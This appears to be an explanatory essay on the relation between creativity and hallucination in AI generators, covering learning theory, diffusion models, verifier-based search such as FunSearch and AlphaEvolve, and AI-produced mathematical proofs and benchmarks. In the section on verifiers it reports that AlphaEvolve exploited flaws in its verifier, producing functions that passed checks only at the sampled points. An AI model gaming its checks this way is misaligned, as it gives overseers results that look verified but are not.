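The third is that both requirements are absolute. A language model that samples in the usual way gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any string. By these definitions it has complete breadth and also hallucinates, even if it would almost never produce a false sentence. A theorem about what a generator could produce is therefore little guide to how often it errs. Kalavasis and colleagues relaxed the breadth requirement to let a generator leave out any finite number of valid strings, but found that it still fails if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

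### How much can a generator cover without errors?

A generator might cover a large part of a language even if it can't cover everything. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, order the strings of a language and measure what share of the first *N* a generator ever produces, as *N* grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can end up with a share of zero. Kleinberg and Wei designed one that also stops making mistakes but always covers at least a fixed positive share.

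They later raised this share to a half, which is the best possible guarantee because the program may not repeat the opponent's examples, and in the worst case the opponent gets to the other half first. This limit comes from the rules of the game, so a program that made more errors couldn't beat it in the worst case either.

Errors become more useful when the opponent may withhold some of the language forever. This is closer to real training, since no collection of text contains everything worth saying. According to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), if the opponent shows only a share α of the language, an error-free program can guarantee covering at most α/2 of the language, or 5% if the examples make up a tenth of it. The program cannot rule out that the withheld strings are invalid, so it has to stay within what the examples support.

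*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets a program make mistakes forever, as long as its error rate tends to zero. For example, a program that errs only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 10 mistakes in its first thousand strings and 20 in its first million. With such mistakes allowed, coverage can approach 100% even when the opponent shows almost nothing, whereas the coverage guaranteed to an error-free program approaches zero.

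This proof shows that allowing errors can widen the range of what a program generates, but the wider range need have little to do with creativity. In the rare rounds, the program can go through every possible string in order, including nonsense. It then eventually produces each withheld string, just as Turing's machine that produces every possible statement eventually produces the true ones. This would take a very long time, because the 30th such guess comes in round 536,870,912.

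Allowing more error doesn't always increase range, either. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied collections with too many languages to number, even in an infinite list. For every error rate above zero, they found a collection that a program can handle only if it errs at least that often. But they also found one for which no amount of error raises coverage above zero. Computer programs can be numbered, so a collection of this size must include languages that no program could generate. These results are therefore further from practice.

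### Range and creativity

The trade-off in these theorems is between accuracy and completeness. Creativity doesn't require completeness, since a poet can be creative without being able to write every good poem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, after a finite number of mistakes, a machine can keep producing new and valid strings without error.

"New" here means only that a string wasn't among the examples. Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to whoever produces them from ideas that are new in human history. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the first sense to study language models, and the game uses it too. The program that counts upwards from the largest number it has seen meets this standard in every round without doing anything admirable.

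The theorems give some reason to worry about cautious systems. A generator that must never be wrong has to stay close to what its examples support, and the most original valid strings may be among those it never produces. The theorems can't confirm this, because they count strings without measuring how original or useful they are.

### Pictures made of patches

Research on image generators comes closer to explaining the mechanism. Developers add random noise to training images, and a diffusion model learns to remove it a little at a time. To make a picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it little by little until an image appears.

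Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a puzzle about this method. A model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, the ideal model moves the noisy image towards all the training images at once. Leaving out some scaling factors,

change = sum over training images of weight × (training image − current image),

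where the weight is the probability that the current image is a noisy version of that training image.

Suppose each image is a single pixel, the two training images have brightness 1 and −1, and the current value is 0.2. The nearer training image gets 60% of the weight when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 83% when it is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when it is 0.2. The pixel also moves towards the nearer image, which increases that image's weight further. The process therefore ends with an exact copy of that image.

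Real diffusion models produce new pictures, so something must stop them from learning the ideal solution. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, a common design for images, and identified two features that do this. The network updates each pixel using only a small neighbourhood around it, which they call locality, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. The second feature alone would produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality as well, each patch of the picture moves towards some training patch independently of distant patches, producing a mosaic of training patches.

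If ten regions of a mosaic could each follow any of 100 training images, there would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible mosaics. Neighbouring patches must match where they overlap, which rules out many of these, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory lets researchers calculate the finished picture from the initial noise without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli had to fit only one quantity, the size of the neighbourhood at each stage. They compared the predictions with the pictures that trained networks made from the same noise. On four standard collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. For networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another, the median was about 0.77 on a collection of object photographs.

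Locality also explains the well-known tendency of image generators to give people and animals the wrong number of limbs. In the late stages of generation, each neighbourhood is too small for one side of the picture to affect the other, so nothing stops a third arm from appearing. Locality thus produces both the new combinations and the extra limbs. The evidence for this shared mechanism is strong because the theory predicts individual pictures, not just averages over many. This explanation also resembles Schacter and Addis's account of imagination and false memory in people.

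### Is missing the target an error?

These models fail in one sense whenever they produce a new picture, because a network that reached the mathematical optimum of its training would only copy the training pictures. But the developers chose the training objective as a means of getting plausible new pictures. A believable face that belongs to no real person is a success by their standard and by the ordinary one.

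A third arm is an error because it conflicts with how people look. The theory shows that a diffusion model must depart from its objective to be creative, but many departures produce no errors. How many do seems to depend on the network's design. Kamb and Ganguli found that attention helps form coherent objects from the mosaics. Networks with attention don't go back to copying, since the mosaic theory still partly predicts their pictures. Extra limbs therefore seem to be a flaw of very local designs that better designs can at least reduce. The networks in the study were small, so the results may not fully apply to commercial image generators.

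### Three ways to reduce hallucination

If hallucination and creativity share a mechanism in language models too, methods that suppress one should suppress the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this, and tested three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce hallucination:

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
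- DoLa compares the predictions at the network's final layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours the tokens that gained most in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt.

The experiments used versions of Llama with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. One test had 199 programming problems, with up to five restrictions on the techniques allowed. Its novelty score was the share of techniques in a model's program that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the other test, three of the models revised stories to satisfy up to 39 requirements, and the score measured how rarely a story repeated sequences of two, three or four words. Both scores are meant to capture divergent thinking. The table gives approximate changes relative to the same model without the method.

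| Method | New techniques in programs | Variety of wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Convergent thinking, measured by correct programs and by coherent stories that met the requirements, hardly changed under any method.

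The effects are relative changes, so they are smaller than they may look. If a quarter of a model's techniques were new, a rise of 12.5% would bring the share to about 28%. Both extreme results also come from the smallest model. The novelty score includes programs that don't work, so a model could raise it by writing strange code that fails.

More seriously, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination in these runs, relying instead on the methods' reputation for reducing it. It is therefore unclear whether Chain of Verification made the models more truthful as well as more inventive. Their conclusion that the link between creativity and hallucination is inherent in language models goes well beyond this evidence. If anything, opposite effects from methods with the same purpose count against a single fixed link. Retrieval may have had no effect because the documents were unsuitable,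 since the researchers paired problems told as stories with technical tutorials.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers investigated the reason for DoLa's effect by training simple classifiers to predict from a network's internal activity whether its answer would be novel. Activity in the early layers predicted novelty best. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's predictions, so it may remove something that novelty depends on. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most associated with novelty and suppressed the five least associated, divergent scores rose and convergent scores didn't fall. This suggests that developers can raise novelty without lowering correctness on these tasks, though the adjusted models might still state more falsehoods.

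### What temperature can and can't do

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a language model's output more varied. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says that low temperatures give accurate but repetitive answers, while high temperatures give more varied answers with more errors. It cites Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), among others, and concludes that whatever enables creative generation necessarily increases the risk of hallucination.

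To see why temperature has this effect, suppose the next word could be a familiar one with a score of 3, a fresh and fitting one with a score of 1, or a wrong one with a score of 0.5.

| Temperature | Familiar word | Fresh word | Wrong word | Fresh words per wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 22.2% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

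Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubles the number of fresh words but multiplies the number of wrong ones by about 2.6. A higher temperature flattens all the differences between scores, so it can't favour good surprises over bad ones.

This trade-off comes from one crude method, so it doesn't show that creativity necessarily brings error. If further training raised the score of the fresh word from 1 to 2 and left the others alone, then at a temperature of 1 the model would choose the fresh word about 25% of the time and the wrong one less than 6%, which would increase novelty while slightly reducing error. The mathematics of sampling doesn't show whether developers can train models to tell fresh words from wrong ones this well.

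### Why models have the same ideas

Later training can also reduce variety for reasons unrelated to avoiding errors. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a conventional story to an odd one. A model trained only to win as many of these comparisons as possible should always write the conventional story, even though 40% of raters prefer the odd one. Neither story is false, so losing this variety doesn't make the model more accurate. Developers usually limit how far such training can move a model from its pretrained version, which preserves some of the variety.

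Recent models have many of the same ideas. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) asked 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to find a connection between two unrelated things and base an invention on it. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 noted that barnacles live on whales and dust mites on mattresses, and proposed adapting the vacuum cleaner into a drone that cleans whales. About one invention in five shared two or more properties with another model's invention for the same pair. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as models from different companies.

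The effect of the company suggests that training data or methods are partly responsible, but a comparison between companies can't show which stage of training matters. The 75 people who did the same tasks scored lower than nearly every model, so the overlap doesn't mean that the models lack creativity by human standards.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares models' creativity scores with their results on MMLU-Pro, a version of the MMLU exam. Scores on Schapiro and colleagues' test correlated with exam results at 0.61. Scores on a test of scientific ideas correlated at only 0.18, and one fairly small model, QwQ-32B-preview, was more original than much larger ones. If creativity depended on a general tendency to err, creativity scores should have fallen as exam results improved, but they did not on either test. However, part of the first correlation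 arises because Schapiro and colleagues' test also rewards usefulness, which a more capable model can supply more easily.

### Novel ideas and useful ones

Among a single model's answers, the more original ones tend to be less useful. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used the test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. In the unmodified model's answers, ratings of originality and usefulness correlated at −0.49, and ratings of surprise and usefulness at −0.64. When *CreativityNeuro* adjusted the model's weights to make its answers more novel, they became less useful.

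They regard this as an example of a fundamental trade-off that earlier theorists predicted. But a correlation of −0.49 allows many exceptions. If both ratings follow a bell curve, about 17% of answers will be above average on both, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated. The correlation may also partly reflect which answers a model gives. If it rarely suggests uses that are both dull and useless, its answers will tend to be good in at least one way, and the two qualities will look more opposed than they are. A useless idea, such as using a brick as a pillow, also isn't a false statement, so the result concerns a different problem from hallucination.

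To see whether the adjustment had only traded usefulness for novelty, the researchers measured how many of the possible combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness ratings were matched or beaten by at least one answer. The adjusted model's answers covered 15.2% more combinations than the original's. That would mean a better set of options overall, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

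## Can creative output be kept and its errors filtered out?

If a generator makes errors whenever it tries something new, a builder can still let it propose answers freely and add a verifier, a procedure that checks whether each answer is correct or good, to discard the failures. If this works, engineers can separate creativity from error, even if a single process inside the generator produces both.

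### Creativity as guessing

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this idea its best-known form in 1960, in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He argued that creative thought, like natural selection, needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of preserving the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that variations are produced without knowing in advance which will work, so they don't have to be random. For example, someone who tries every combination on a lock in order is guessing blindly, because they don't know which one will open it.

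The philosopher Karl Popper described science in similar terms in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). No number of observations can prove a general theory, but a single one can refute it, so scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. Most bold theories fail, and Popper thought scientists learn from the failures.

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations and criticise them. Explanations, in his view, don't follow from data, so a mind has to guess them, and guesses can be wrong. This seems to imply that a mind incapable of error could not discover anything.

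That conclusion is right about guesses but less clearly right about beliefs. A chess player who considers a losing move, sees the refutation and plays something else hasn't made a mistake. Likewise, a mind could consider false explanations without ever believing one, as long as its criticism caught every false guess. This is possible in formal mathematics, where a machine could go through all possible proofs in order and release only those that a proof checker accepts, though it would be far too slow to be useful. Deutsch could reply that such a machine explains nothing, and that no test in science catches every false theory. His claim is therefore more plausible for explanations of the world than for proofs.

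### Are good ideas really blind?

Critics of Campbell object that good proposals are guided. An expert's first guesses are far better than chance, and so were the moves that AlphaGo's network suggested for its search to examine. Language models are also guided when they write programs, and they often produce a working one at the first attempt. Random typing would practically never produce an interesting program, because a keyboard offers about 95 characters and there are 95¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁸, ways to type a hundred of them.

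Campbell answered that the knowledge guiding a guess came from earlier trial and error. This is hard to test, because a defender can always say the blind guessing happened earlier. But the case for a verifier rests only on the weaker claim that guidance makes good proposals more common without identifying them. If a generator could reliably pick out its own good proposals, it wouldn't need a separate verifier.

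### How FunSearch found a record

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, implements Campbell's three ingredients in software. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. One of its tests was the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each card in Set has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. At most 20 of the 81 cards can be laid out without including such a triple. The cap set problem is to find the largest triple-free collection for any number of features.

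1. The researchers write a program that builds a collection by adding one card at a time and skipping any that would complete a triple. They leave one function for the system to improve, which decides the order in which the program tries the cards.
2. FunSearch takes two earlier versions of this function from a store, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new version.
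4. An evaluator runs the program. It discards versions that crash or take too long, and scores the rest by the size of the collection.
5. The surviving versions go into the store and can appear in later prompts. The store consists of separate groups. From time to time FunSearch empties the worse half of them and restarts each with a program from a better group, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

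With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards. FunSearch found a collection of 512 without a triple, beating the previous record of 496. Any two cards determine the third that would complete their triple, so a computer can verify the collection almost instantly by checking its 130,816 pairs. But MIT Technology Review reported at the time that finding it took a couple of million suggestions and a few dozen repetitions of the whole process, so nearly all the proposals must have failed or added nothing.

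AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor system, rewrites whole programs and uses stronger language models. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. A later system from several of the same researchers searches for formal proofs instead of high-scoring programs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. Their agent settled nine of 353 statements based on Erdős problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note that these nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

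### What a 1% leak does

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is good, that proposals are independent of one another and that the verifier never errs. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

A thousand tries give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and 2,995 tries give a 95% chance. Everything the system accepts is right, although its generator is wrong 99.9% of the time. A system can therefore be far more reliable than its generator, even though the generator is as fallible as before.

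Now suppose that the verifier accepts every good proposal but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 are good and 99,900 are bad. The verifier accepts all 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only 9% of what it accepts is right. Making more proposals doesn't help, because good and bad acceptances grow together. In general, if *p* is the share of good proposals and *f* is the rate of false acceptance,

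share of accepted proposals that are good = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Good proposals | Verifier accepts 1% of bad ones | Verifier accepts 0.01% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |

Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers. False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. Discarding half of the good proposals roughly doubles the number of tries needed, but lets no errors through.

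The calculation also assumes that bad proposals pass the verifier by chance. A search that learns from its scores can do worse, because a proposal that exploits a flaw in the verifier scores well and is used to generate the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting such flaws. For example, when a function had to stay positive but the verifier checked only selected points, the system could find functions that were not positive between those points.

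### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372. If so, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The true success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

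About 42% of the results came with a complete, machine-checkable proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

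Outside checking has been slower. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification.

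Experts have looked most closely at a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8. Outsiders have rerun a Lean version of this proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the argument. The mathematician Alexander Dunn said in October that he believed a companion manuscript with a weaker bound, 11/12, was correct. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) found no sign that both manuscripts had completed peer review by 29 October.

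Weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which accepted every step.

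The search for this proof was far from blind. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Mathematicians will need months to find out what ideas the proof contains. For now they have a verified result but not the kind of understanding that Deutsch considers the point of an explanation.

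### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. A program could easily "prove" that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes if it redefined "prime" to mean any positive whole number. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

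A mismatch can also arise between the formal proof and the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) makes clear that the certificate does not verify the paper that people read.

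A proof checker doesn't measure novelty either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions came from existing papers, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom had missed when he listed the problems as open. The solutions could all have been valid without being creative.

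### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Companies usually announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders can't tell how often such a search works. Epoch AI therefore set up a test with a fixed list of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom chose as important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a Lean proof that the conjecture is true or false. To prevent cheating, the checking software compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, then rechecks the whole proof from scratch.

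Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Its whole run cost roughly $20,000, most of it spent on failed attempts, so the total cost per solution was about $10,000.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems:

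| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Astra made 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none. The calculation that led to 2,995 tries assumed that every try has the same chance of success, but here the chance evidently depended on the problem. Repetition helped with problems like 548, which Astra sometimes solved. On a problem Astra can't solve, more tries may only increase the cost, much as averaging can't remove a systematic error. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

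These scores probably understate what AI can do in mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can formalise it. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, counting all sources, and many came from OpenAI's October release.

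### When checking is expensive

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose, which takes experts a long time to check. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, needed thirty referees to judge 39 submissions in its second round. Having models check one another hasn't been an easy substitute. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in the first round, the best public models proved two of ten results, and networks of models that looked for mistakes in each other's work added only one more. Models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors, in which case a second verifier helps little.

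Outside mathematics and programming, a reliable verifier may not exist. Readers disagree about fiction, so there is no agreed standard for checking a story. A government can't rerun a decade under a different tax policy to compare the results. New scientific concepts can take decades to judge. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A verifier based on expert opinion in the 1920s would have filtered it out as an error.

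Early judgements of AI-generated research ideas can be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had more than 100 specialists in language processing write proposals or review them without knowing which came from a language model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', but they agreed with one another on which ideas were better only about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model also repeated itself, and only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct.

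In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. Reviewers' difficulty in judging an idea from its description may depend less on the model.

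Carrying out an idea is a better test than reading about it, but it takes much longer. If one research idea in 1,000 were good and each took 100 hours to test, one person would need about 150 working years to test the 2,995 ideas required for a 95% chance of finding a good one.
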